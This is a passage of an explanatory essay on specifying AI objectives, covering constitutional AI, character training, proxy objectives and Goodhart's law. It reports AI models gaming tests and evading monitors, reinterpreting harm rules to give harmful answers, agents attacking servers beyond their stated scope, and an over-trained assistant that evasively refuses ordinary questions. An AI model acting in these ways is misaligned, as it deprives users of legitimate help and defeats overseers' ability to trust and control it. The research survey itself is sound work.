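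Understanding the good would guarantee that a superintelligence pursued it only if a strong form of moral realism were true. Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover them, and knowing them must compel it to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but gives it some probability. He also admits that his own argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a system can hold on to any final goal, which would be false if the tall order were true.

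The reply "so what" no longer works when the objective is the good itself, because any discovery about what is good would also be a discovery about what the system is trying to achieve. The third part of the tall order would then be unnecessary, since the designers would have supplied the motive. This helps only if the objective refers to goodness. If it refers to a proxy, such as the output of a smile detector, the system will respond to a discovery about goodness just as the Go player does. So even if a superintelligence would certainly learn what people mean by "good", somebody still has to connect its objective to what it has learned.

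### Objectives written as sentences

Language models seem to offer that connection. A program that handles only explicit definitions cannot use the instruction "Do what is best for humanity", but a language model can apply it to a case and usually gives a sensible answer. Loosemore had expected something similar. He thought the stories about jars were plausible only for AIs that reason with explicit logical statements. He preferred systems in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, because the values of such systems would take account of context. Language models are much more like these systems than the logical AIs he criticised.

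A sentence describing the good has to be turned into a score before a system can maximise it. Developers can put the sentence in a model's prompt, ask one model to use it to grade another's answers, or train a model on documents that describe a character with those values. In each case, what the sentence means in practice depends on the network that interprets it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares such a model to a judge. A judge starts with written rules and earlier cases, and if several readings fit them equally well, she has to choose by appealing to something like justice or policy. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought it hard to make rules for the future because legislators do not know which facts will arise and have not fully settled what they want. Similarly, hardly anyone has settled what they want a superintelligence to do with other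 galaxies. If a judge reads a law badly, a higher court can overrule her, but people might have no way to overrule a superintelligence that had already acted on its reading.

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, that language models had weakened the case that value specification is hard. In an older thought experiment by Yudkowsky, you ask a genie to get your mother out of a building, and it throws her out. The story suggested that giving a machine common sense about what people value would be very hard. Yet GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person, in plain text that anyone could check. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and use the answers as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human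 values, or that having such a function would solve the problem of making another system adopt it.

Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered that Barnett had misunderstood the argument. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett agreed that they had never doubted it would understand human values. But he said they had also stressed, including in a 2016 talk by Yudkowsky, the separate problem of identifying valuable outcomes for an advanced system. Defenders of MIRI pointed out that in the fable Yudkowsky told in that talk, the AI could already understand English.

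Another reply is that if developers point a superintelligence at whatever a language model would identify as worth optimising, small flaws in the model's picture of how people reflect could grow into large differences in the final goal. One commenter suggested that Barnett used "human values" to mean roughly what people say when asked about their values, while his critics meant what people would conclude after a long and idealised process of reflection. GPT-4's ability to supply the first does not imply that it could supply the second.

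Barnett was right that nobody now needs to define happiness in terms of memory registers to get a usable judgement about it, which is an important change. But matching an average person's judgement guarantees little under strong optimisation. The earlier guarantee of a near-best outcome holds only if errors are small for every outcome, including those nobody has ever described. Average people are not that accurate about strange futures, and they often disagree.

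MIRI's distinction between knowing and caring also fits less well when a language model supplies the score. In the smiley-face story, one component held the system's knowledge of people and another held its objective. Here the same network understands the request and grades the result, so the grade can reflect what the network understands. But a separate optimiser would still select for high grades, whether or not they resulted from the model's mistakes.

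### Training a model on what is best for humanity

Kundu, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested a version of this idea in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), asking whether a model could learn to behave well from little more than "do what's best for humanity". They used constitutional AI, a method in which a language model guided by written principles does much of the grading that human raters would otherwise do.

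1. Starting from 44 questions that people had written, a language model generated 97,706 questions designed to bring out troubling traits in an AI, such as a wish for power.
2. A fairly small model with 6.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) wrote two answers to each question.
3. A feedback model with 175 billion parameters read the question, both answers and one of nine principles chosen at random. It gave the probability that each answer was the better one by that principle.
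4. The researchers trained a preference model on these probabilities. It gives any answer a single numerical score.
5. They trained an assistant by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

During training, only the feedback model in step 3 was given the principles. In the terms used for the railway example, the assistant's objective was a proxy for a proxy, because it learned to raise the number from step 4, which predicted another model's judgements about what would be good for humanity.

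For comparison, the researchers trained another preference model on specific principles, four for each of five traits. Three of the traits were saying that it wants to gain power, to survive or to copy itself, and the other two were a taste for risk and insistence on having an identity. They then gave both kinds of preference model nine sets of about a thousand multiple-choice questions and counted how often the harmless answer got the higher score. The general principles did reasonably well on all nine sets and nearly as well as the specific ones on some. They did worst on insistence on self-identity, where the model scored the harmless answer higher nearly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected with the good of humanity.

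The researchers trained preference models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters, and on these traits the general principles seemed to work only at 175 billion. Smaller models did fairly well at recognising ordinary harmful content. On that task, the largest model trained on general principles beat one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. This is some evidence for the optimistic view, since greater capability made the model better at applying a vague principle.

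However, the nine principles were narrower than the slogan. Four were about which answer shows less threat, risk or harm to humanity. Three were about whether the AI puts humanity before its own interests or desires only humanity's good. Only two were about what a person who cares about humanity would prefer. The questions in step 1 were also about an AI's character. The experiment therefore tested whether a model could recognise answers that sound dangerous or selfish, which is much easier than ranking possible futures.

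The appendix on over-training describes a version of the assistant trained only on the good-for-humanity scores, with no data on helpfulness. At the start of training, when asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, it chose immortality and looked forward to gaining power over time. After about 250 steps, it said it had no desires and left such questions to humans. By 500 steps, it declined to give advice on such matters and offered mental health resources. It responded similarly when asked what it would do if it were invisible in a high school for a day.

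Kundu and colleagues think the best point was around step 250, when people's comparisons showed this assistant to be as harmless as a standard one. After that it became evasive and less helpful, and its harmlessness ratings also fell because raters had instructions to mark down evasive answers. Yet the same assistant scored as the safest of the three they compared on a separate automatic measure of harmfulness, so someone relying on that measure would have thought training was still going well. Adding human judgements of helpfulness to the preference model's data prevented the evasiveness, and the resulting assistant was as helpful as the standard one and nearly as harmless.

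The evasiveness also makes the headline results harder to interpret. Both good-for-humanity assistants expressed much less desire for power or survival than the standard one. But they declined to state any preference, so they answered "no" to nearly every question about whether they would make a given statement, whether it concerned power or immigration. An assistant that has learned to deny having desires will do well on a test for dangerous desires even if training has not changed its motives. Kundu and colleagues say that they studied models' statements and did not assume that the models want anything. They also warn that the AI has to interpret a single broad principle for itself, and that its interpretation will depend on culture, language and era.

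### What later training does to a written character

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared 185 principles with people's choices between answers. Positively worded principles, such as asking for the most reliable answer, matched those choices better than negatively worded ones, such as asking for the least unreliable answer. But models trained on such principles followed the negative ones well and struggled with the positive ones. If this holds more widely, it is a difficulty for a broad objective, because people who ask for the good want more than the absence of harm.

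By 2026 many researchers were studying character training, which teaches a model to behave like an agent with a described set of values. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a moderately risk-averse agent and trained four open models to match the description. They set an exact target for caution, at which an even chance of winning $100 is worth about $38 for certain. The training used open-ended situations and no menus of options with stated probabilities, but the models still became more risk-averse when tested on such menus.

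Dhoot and colleagues then made the test harder by changing its format, for example by hiding the decision in a larger piece of work. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice in 90 and 95 percent of cases, against 46 to 57 percent for models trained on worked examples from the original test. On the two Gemma models, training on examples did at least as well. As side effects, all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, and the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every item close to a threshold like the $38 one. The researchers could detect that error because they had a formula for the right answer, but nobody has such a formula for the good.

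A more troubling case is later training that rewards the opposite of what the character description asks for. Developers can do this by accident, for instance by giving full marks on a programming task to a program that cheats its tests. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied the effect of such training on gpt-oss-20b, an open model with about 20 billion parameters. They first taught it a constitution with five rules, including rules to avoid serious harm, to be honest and never to game an evaluation, and then rewarded it for breaking one of the five.

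In the first experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, while still penalising it for answering the plain versions. After 60 steps, the original model's rate of harmful answers to the rewritten requests had risen from 8 to 82 percent, while character-trained models had reached 60 percent. By 120 steps, the character-trained models were about as harmful as the original. When the researchers kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate at 120 steps was still 65 percent. A model whose character training had left out the rule against harm became harmful about as slowly as the other character-trained models, so the rule cannot explain the delay.

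The models retained the rule. Before 92 percent of the character-trained models' harmful answers, their written reasoning included an argument that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34 percent for the original model after the same training. Reminding the models of their constitution did not restore their refusals. The models used their understanding of the rule to find a reading that allowed what training had rewarded. This differs from both cases that Loosemore and Yudkowsky argued about, in which a system blindly follows a literal instruction or openly disregards what people meant.

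The second experiment rewarded cheating on programming tasks. The researchers then measured cheating on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. The original model's cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent on one set of these tasks, and the character-trained models also learned to cheat. Mixing in questions about the constitution, which made up about a quarter of the training, did not reduce the cheating. On another set of tasks, automatic monitors detected a smaller share of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original's, apparently because the character-trained models cheated on tasks where cheating is harder to notice.

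Some of the character survived outside the behaviour the researchers rewarded. On short written tasks unlike the programming ones, the character-trained models still cheated only about half as often as the original model. Khursheed and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which the effects of such training largely persisted through later training that did not reward the opposite behaviour. They cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues as finding that explaining the values behind rules makes models less likely to reinterpret those rules. In the gpt-oss-20b experiments, giving reasons in the constitution made little difference, but Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model per constitution and used a contrived reward that strongly encouraged the wrong behaviour.

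They suggest that opposing rewards might help explain some real incidents. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A Claude model from Anthropic kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. In both cases the system could state the relevant limit, or at least the distinction between real and simulated targets, but carried on.

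### Broad values with firm limits

These experiments are good evidence that models can understand a broad instruction and act on it in ordinary cases, but none of the models is close to being a maximiser. An assistant writes one answer at a time, and even in training it tries only a tiny fraction of the answers it could give. The preference model in Kundu and colleagues' experiment learned from pairs of answers by a small model, so it never had to score a plan for changing the world. A superintelligence that maximised the same score would search far beyond those answers, and a good record on them would tell us little about what it would find. It might also know when people were testing it. Kundu and colleagues raise this problem, noting that more capable systems may be able to distinguish their stated objectives from hidden ones.

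Developers have not in practice asked a model simply to maximise the good. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how its models should behave, around five values. The foundation, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is faithfulness to human intent, and the others are harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Models should serve what people value, usually guided by instructions, but only within firm boundaries and under human oversight. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. It relies mostly on judgement and broad values, but gives priority to not undermining human oversight and adds a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping anyone to build weapons that could cause mass casualties.

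When a system chooses by scoring every outcome, an error anywhere in the scoring can decide the result. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that errors are easier to tolerate when firm limits rule out some options whatever their score. The essay accepts that strange motivations would be a serious problem in a system that pursued its own long-term goals. But its aim is a system that follows instructions safely, and the most important motives for that are those that make the system reject any option that involves going rogue. Such a system could have a rather poor idea of the best possible future and still be safe, because it would not be trying to bring that future about.

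Relying on limits is a better plan than giving a maximiser a sentence about the good of humanity, but limits also need interpreting. Khursheed and colleagues' constitutions included the firm rule "Do not help anyone cause serious harm", but the models that had learned it decided that it did not apply to a shiv.

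## Goods left out or given the wrong weight

Designers who cannot rely on firm limits or on a system's own reading of "the good" can still list more goods in its objective. An objective that names happiness, health, freedom and beauty looks safer than one that names only happiness. How much safer depends on what a maximiser does with the goods the list omits, and on how accurately the designers have weighted the goods it includes.

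### What happens to a missing good

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. True value rises with every attribute. Raising an attribute uses limited resources, so beyond some point the system can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The designers' proxy covers only J of the L attributes, and the system raises the proxy as high as it can.

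Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

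Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6.5 each, and nothing can fall below zero. The total starts at 17. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, so it keeps rising as the system shifts attention towards them and takes equally from the other two. The total climbs to 20 when all four attributes reach 5, then falls to about 14 when no diversity or well-being is left.

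Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If one of them were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute inside the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the system could not have finished. This happens even if the system has no hostility to the missing good, as long as that good uses something that a listed good could use instead.

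That proof does not show that the final state is bad. A further theorem gives conditions under which true value eventually drops below any chosen level. One condition, called compactness, is roughly that any large enough change to the world, in any direction, either needs more resources than are available or leaves the world worth less than that level. This holds, for example, if value and resource use are both sums over separate attributes, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources, and the value gained from each extra unit of resources shrinks towards zero. The other condition is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough.

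The proof takes the set of feasible states worth at least the chosen level and picks the one with the highest proxy score. The system can raise that score further by lowering an attribute the proxy omits and using the freed resources to increase one it includes. The highest scores therefore lie outside the set of states that are good enough. If that set is not compact, there is at least one incomplete proxy that a system could maximise while true value kept returning to an adequate level.

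A referee who reviewed *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for the NeurIPS conference in 2020 complained that the paper relies heavily on its assumptions, especially the assumption that value and cost rise with every attribute. Under that assumption, reducing a good that the objective omits always frees resources. But real goods often support one another. Healthy people produce more, so an objective that rewarded production but omitted health would still give a system a reason to keep its workers well, at least until it could replace them with machines.

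A good left out of the objective can be neglected even when nothing competes with it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on training language models, considers a model that can answer a question correctly whether or not it follows the user's other requirements. If training rewards only correctness, both kinds of answer score the same, and the model has no reason to follow those requirements. The paper proves that ignoring them is strictly suboptimal once training also rewards following them.

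### Whether the result is worse than today

Neth accepts that a maximiser drives missing goods to their minimum but criticises compactness as a test of whether this does harm. Compactness holds in his example, where happiness x and beauty y must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither can fall below zero, and true value is x + y. A system that maximises only happiness produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This is much worse than a starting point of 3 units of each, but slightly better than a starting point of 2 units of each.

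Compactness also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth adds such a limit to the same example, and the system neglects beauty as before. So compactness can fail when the maximiser makes the world worse, even if it holds when the maximiser improves the world.

He proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It requires that some good missing from the system's objective is above its minimum today, and that if that good fell to its minimum, every world achievable with the available resources would be worse than the present one. If both conditions hold, the system eventually leaves people worse off than if it had done nothing. Actual Balance is easier to think about because designers can apply it to one good at a time. Many people would say that a world with no freedom is worse than today's, however healthy and well fed everyone is, but hardly anyone would say so of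 a world without ornamental gardens. The result covers only the eventual outcome, not how soon things go wrong.

### Wrong weights and missing goods compared

An objective that names every good can still give them the wrong weights. The following example is an original illustration of how much less harm this usually does. A system divides resources R among four goods, giving xᵢ to good i, and true value is

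V = w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + w₃ ln x₃ + w₄ ln x₄

The weights add up to 1. As before, the logarithm stands for diminishing returns, and the best plan gives good i the share wᵢR. If the designers wrote weights vᵢ instead, the maximiser gives it vᵢR, and the difference in true value is

Loss = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/vᵢ)

Multiplying all the resources by c adds ln c to the value, so a loss of D is as bad as having only e^(−D) times the resources. The table uses this more intuitive scale for four goods that are in fact equally important.

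| Weights in the objective | Equivalent loss of resources |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0% |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 11% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 45% |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333, 0.001 | 69% |
| Three equal weights and one of a millionth | 94% |
| Three equal weights and one of zero | 100% |

The designers in the second row gave one good four times the weight of an equally important one, yet they lost only about a ninth of what they had. Getting the weights exactly right would gain them very little. In the last row the loss has no limit, and no amount of the other three goods makes up for it.

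The loss in that row is probably too high, since some of a neglected good may survive as a by-product of the others. Suppose that twenty goods are equally important, and that any good missing from the list stays at 1 percent of its ideal level without using resources. An objective that lists only five of them is then as bad as losing 96 percent of all resources. The equivalent loss is 86 percent with ten goods listed, 61 percent with fifteen and 17 percent with nineteen. A longer list is therefore safer, but more than half of the benefit comes from adding the last five goods, which are presumably the ones designers are most likely to forget.

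The results are very different if value is linear, so that V = Σ wᵢxᵢ and the hundredth unit of a good is worth as much as the first. The maximiser then puts everything into whichever good its objective ranks highest, as in the earlier case of happiness and friendship. This loses no value when the four goods are equally valuable, even if the objective omits three of them. In a similar case from Neth, x + y cannot exceed 5, true value is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone, so maximising the proxy also maximises true value.

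When value is linear in resources, an objective that ranks the wrong thing highest can lose most or all of the possible value. If the true weights of four goods are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the system puts everything into the last one, the result is worth a quarter of the best possible. If it puts everything into something worthless, such as programs that meet a definition of happiness but feel nothing, the result is worth nothing.

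Designers who do not know whether value is linear or has diminishing returns have a reason to assume diminishing returns. Suppose they do so, weight four goods equally and split resources R evenly, but value is in fact linear with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The even split is worth 0.25R when 0.4R was possible, a loss of 37.5 percent. With four goods, the loss from an even split can never exceed 75 percent, even if three of them are worthless. If designers instead assume linear value when returns diminish, three goods get nothing and the loss has no limit. A utilitarian who is confident that value is linear would object that this caution sacrifices a lot of value, and for long lists of goods it does. With a thousand candidates of which only one matters, an even split loses 99.9 percent.

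### Repairing an incomplete list

*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* describes a system that knows its list of what people value is incomplete. People care about 105 variables. The system knows five of them, and knows that the other 100 are among a further 1,000, but not which ones they are. It has a budget of 1,000, with diminishing returns. If it maximises only the five known variables, it spends 200 on each and nothing on the rest. If it maximises the expected average of all 105, it also spends something on the unknown ones, but very little on "stiff" variables, which need forty times as much investment for the same effect.

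*Using expected utility for Good(hart)* then changes the objective to the lowest value among the 105 variables people care about. With 40 stiff variables, there is less than a 2 percent chance that people care about none of them, so the system raises all 1,005 variables together. This protects every candidate good but spreads the budget thinly. Even without stiff variables, each one would get about 1 unit, compared with 9.5 if the budget went only to the 105 that matter.

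This is an improvement, and it shows that a maximiser need not neglect a good merely because people were unsure about it. According to the post, however, somebody has to supply the 1,000 candidates, and the model allows only for variables that people want to be high. If people might instead want a variable to be low, raising it could do harm. A later post on the same subject, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, accepts that the problem will always remain if some key variables are missing altogether.

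Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for fixes that do not require the objective to list every candidate good. The simplest is for the system to hold every missing attribute constant. Among the states the system can still reach, the proxy can then match true value exactly, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. But the system would need some way to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A NeurIPS referee added that holding them constant is often undesirable. For example, if a tree is growing and its height is not in the proxy, the system has to keep cutting it back.

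Another repair is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because in the worst case the system destroys a huge amount of an attribute missing from the proxy for a tiny gain before anyone can react, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which takes from missing attributes only the resources it uses to increase listed ones. People list the J attributes for which a little more of those resources would add the most true value, let the system take a small step, then choose again. Each step improves the world, as long as the system does not change things faster than people can respond.

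Combining the two repairs gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, people list only the attributes for which extra resources would add the most and the least true value, and the system holds everything else constant. The system then moves resources from where they do little good to where they do a lot, and the world converges on the best state the available resources allow.

People need to know a great deal to do this. As Neth and a NeurIPS referee point out, they would have to know how much each attribute adds to true value in each state, and anyone who knew that could write the true objective and wouldn't need proxies. Neth suggests a more modest version, in which people stop the system when they notice that things are getting worse and then write a better proxy. They then need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but even that can be hard to judge when effects take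 years to appear or when something else caused the decline. This version also assumes that the system lets people switch it off. The speed requirement may be even harder for a superintelligence to meet, since it could remake much of the world before anyone had judged the first step.

### Lists that do not stay complete

All of this assumes a fixed set of attributes. Even then, according to Neth, an objective sensitive to everything people value is too complicated to write down, and any objective they can write down is too narrow to be right. Another NeurIPS referee doubted that a fixed list of numbers could represent human preferences about broad tasks.

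*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifying what an AI should do with writing a contract, which can never provide for everything that might happen. Drafters leave out some terms by mistake and others because thinking them through would take too much work. A contract can work despite its gaps because the parties can renegotiate and courts can fill in what they left out. A maximiser with a fixed objective has no similar way to fill gaps unless its designers build one.

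Some goods are missing from every list because nobody has yet been able to take them away. A careful list of goods written in 1900 would not have included freedom from having one's location recorded every minute, since no one could have recorded it. A superintelligence would make many more things possible, and in searching for a higher score it would tend to find the ones that threaten unlisted goods, because sacrificing those goods is often an easy way to improve the listed ones. In the model's terms, a list that once covered all L attributes would now cover only L of L + 1, and the missing good is liable to fall to its minimum.

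The search can also find new ways to score well on the goods already listed, such as artificial companions that count as friends but ask nothing of anyone. *The Specification Trap* argues that consent a system obtains by building a synthetic relationship with a user is a new ethical category, which did not exist when designers wrote the instruction "respect user autonomy". Likewise, "transparency" has to mean something more demanding once a system can invent convincing explanations of its own behaviour.

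*The Specification Trap* (2025) also argues that collecting new data about people's preferences would not solve the problem, because people would express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too strong, because people invent words for new wrongs, and researchers can then ask about them. But this may take years, and it helps only if someone can change the objective before the system has maximised the old one.

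The threat to acceptability comes mainly from omitting goods that people already enjoy but never thought to mention. Omitting new goods is less alarming. Suppose that a superintelligence could create some wonderful form of art or experience that no human has imagined, but its objective gives this no weight. Nobody would be worse off than they are now without it, so the future might fall far short of near-best and still be acceptable.

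### When the concepts themselves change

Designers define each good in terms of some model of the world, and the system may later replace that model with a better one. De Blanc (2011) calls the resulting problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*; an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. He imagines a system whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The system then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined. It can now predict the world better, but its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

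De Blanc tried to solve the problem in a tiny case. A system believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five positions. His program looked for a translation between the two models that let each one predict the other's behaviour and observations as closely as possible. The best result from ten runs matched the right-hand ends of the two corridors, so the goal survived, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it would take too much computation for large models.

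Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers the goal of making as much diamond as possible, which seems much easier to define than happiness. Diamond is carbon in which each atom is bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose a system can consider only theories in which atoms are fundamental. When it sees evidence of quantum physics, the simplest theory it can consider is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating what it sees. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and nobody can say what it would do in ours.

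A better design would let the system adopt the new physics and redefine carbon as atoms with six protons. But the system then has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, counts towards diamond. Arbital compares this with the question of whether chimpanzees are people. Once we describe a person as a combination of mental abilities, we have to decide how to treat animals that have only some of them. The old concept never settled such cases, so anyone who redefines it makes a new judgement about what matters. The system could ask its programmers, but it would need a definition of "programmer" that still worked under the new physics.

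There is some reason to expect many concepts to survive. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that neural networks appear to contain many concepts humans recognise, and that different networks largely converge on similar ones. They then consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them by different hidden variables. Each agent's variables fully account for the connection between the observations, and Wentworth and Lorell prove when a translation between the two sets of variables must exist.

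One agent can guarantee that its variable is a function of another agent's only if its variable meets two conditions, called redundancy and mediation. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium meets both. You can work out the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, which is redundancy. Once you know the temperature, you learn nothing more about one chunk from the detailed state of another, which is mediation. So a system whose new model explained the same chunks would still contain the information needed to work out the temperature, whatever fundamental objects the model used.

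So de Blanc's temperature goal has a good chance of surviving a revolution in physics, at least for a gas at equilibrium, but it is much less clear that friendship or dignity would. Wentworth and Lorell show that variables of this kind do not always exist, and we may learn far less about a friendship from a single conversation than about a gas's temperature from a chunk of it. Their guarantee also concerns information, so it would not settle Arbital's question about chimpanzees. Two models could match on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain without either specifying how much its life should count.

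## Errors in measuring value when the search is very large

Even if an objective includes every good that people care about, with the right weights, estimates of how much of each good a particular plan would produce can be wrong. Suppose these estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. A plan can then get the highest score because it is very good or because its value has been badly overestimated.

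In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly 0, and the estimates vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 such options the figure would be about 2, and with a million about 4.9.

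Expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that if the true values of three options are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73 percent of the time. If they are 3 apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98 percent.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse makes estimates too optimistic but does not make the decisions bad. The winner's curse is similar, in that the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

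Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand, and adjusting unreliable estimates more. Suppose that true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that values and errors are both normally distributed. The best guess at a plan's true value is then its score divided by the sum of 1 and the error's variance. A plan that scores 6 with an error variance of 4 is worth about 1.2, while a plan that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 is worth about 1.5, so the lower-scoring plan is the better choice.

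A superintelligence could presumably do this calculation better than we can, but it would have a reason to do so only if it treated the score as evidence about true value rather than as its objective.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

The optimiser's curse is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure which tracks what we want tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart stated the original version in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, building on an earlier classification by Garrabrant.

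In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error. Alexander illustrated this effect with grip strength, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the similar example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody who uses an inexact measure can avoid this effect.

In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches cases where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk. Sometimes the cause is an oversimplified model, such as a straight line that fits a curve well only over a short range. In other cases the relationship itself changes. For instance, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal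 Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Causal Goodhart happens when somebody's action breaks the link between measure and goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

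A network trained on human judgements to score outcomes could fail in all four ways. It will make some random mistakes about ordinary cases, and its scores for a galaxy of digital minds are extrapolations. A maximiser might also change the people whose judgements the network predicts, and other agents might tamper with the training data. Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of these problems, so it is useful to see how much damage it can do alone.

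### The best of a million plans

Suppose a system compares a million plans. Each plan has a true value V and an error X, both drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The plan's score is U = V + X.

Suppose a search scores a million options, and each score is the option's true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest true value averages about 4.9. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages 4.9 × √2, or about 6.9. Value and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the highest score, and the option with that score has an average true value of about 3.4.

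Anyone who believed the score would expect twice the value they got. The plan with the highest true value is worth 4.9, so the error also loses about 30 percent of the possible value. Even so, the chosen plan, worth 3.4, is better than all but about 3 in 10,000 of the plans, and a larger search would find a better one.

Suppose instead that the values stay the same, but every error is at least 1 and the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x³. An error above 10 then happens once in a thousand plans, and an error above 100 once in a million. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme result shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The table gives approximate averages for both kinds of error.

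| Plans compared | True value of the best plan | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| A million | 4.9 | 3.4 | 0.04 |
| A trillion | 7.1 | 5.0 | 0.0004 |

With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring of a million plans typically scores over 100. Its true value can account for only a few of those points, so true value has hardly any influence on which plan is chosen, and the chosen plan is little better than one picked at random. Searching more plans makes this worse, because the largest error grows much faster than the highest true value.

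A score of 100 could come from a value of 50 and an error of 50, but the chance of a value that high is less than one in 10^500, while the chance of an error of 100 is one in a million. If the errors were instead normally distributed, large errors would be as improbable as large values, and a high score would most likely come from equal amounts of each.

The measure's overall accuracy does not reveal this. The heavy-tailed errors have a variance of 0.75, and the normal errors have a variance of 1, so across all plans the score with heavy-tailed errors correlates slightly better with true value (0.76 compared with 0.71). A designer who chose the measure with the higher correlation would therefore choose the one with heavy-tailed errors, which is worse in a very large search.

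### What mathematicians have proved

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. They assume that true value and error are independent, and consider the options that score above some threshold. As the threshold rises, the expected true value of these options falls back to the overall average if the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger technical sense) and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter. It grows without limit if the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit.

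"Catastrophic" here means that all the gains from optimisation are lost, though the outcome need not be worse than with no optimisation. The forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* compares this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a new task loses its skill at an old one but does not become much worse than random.

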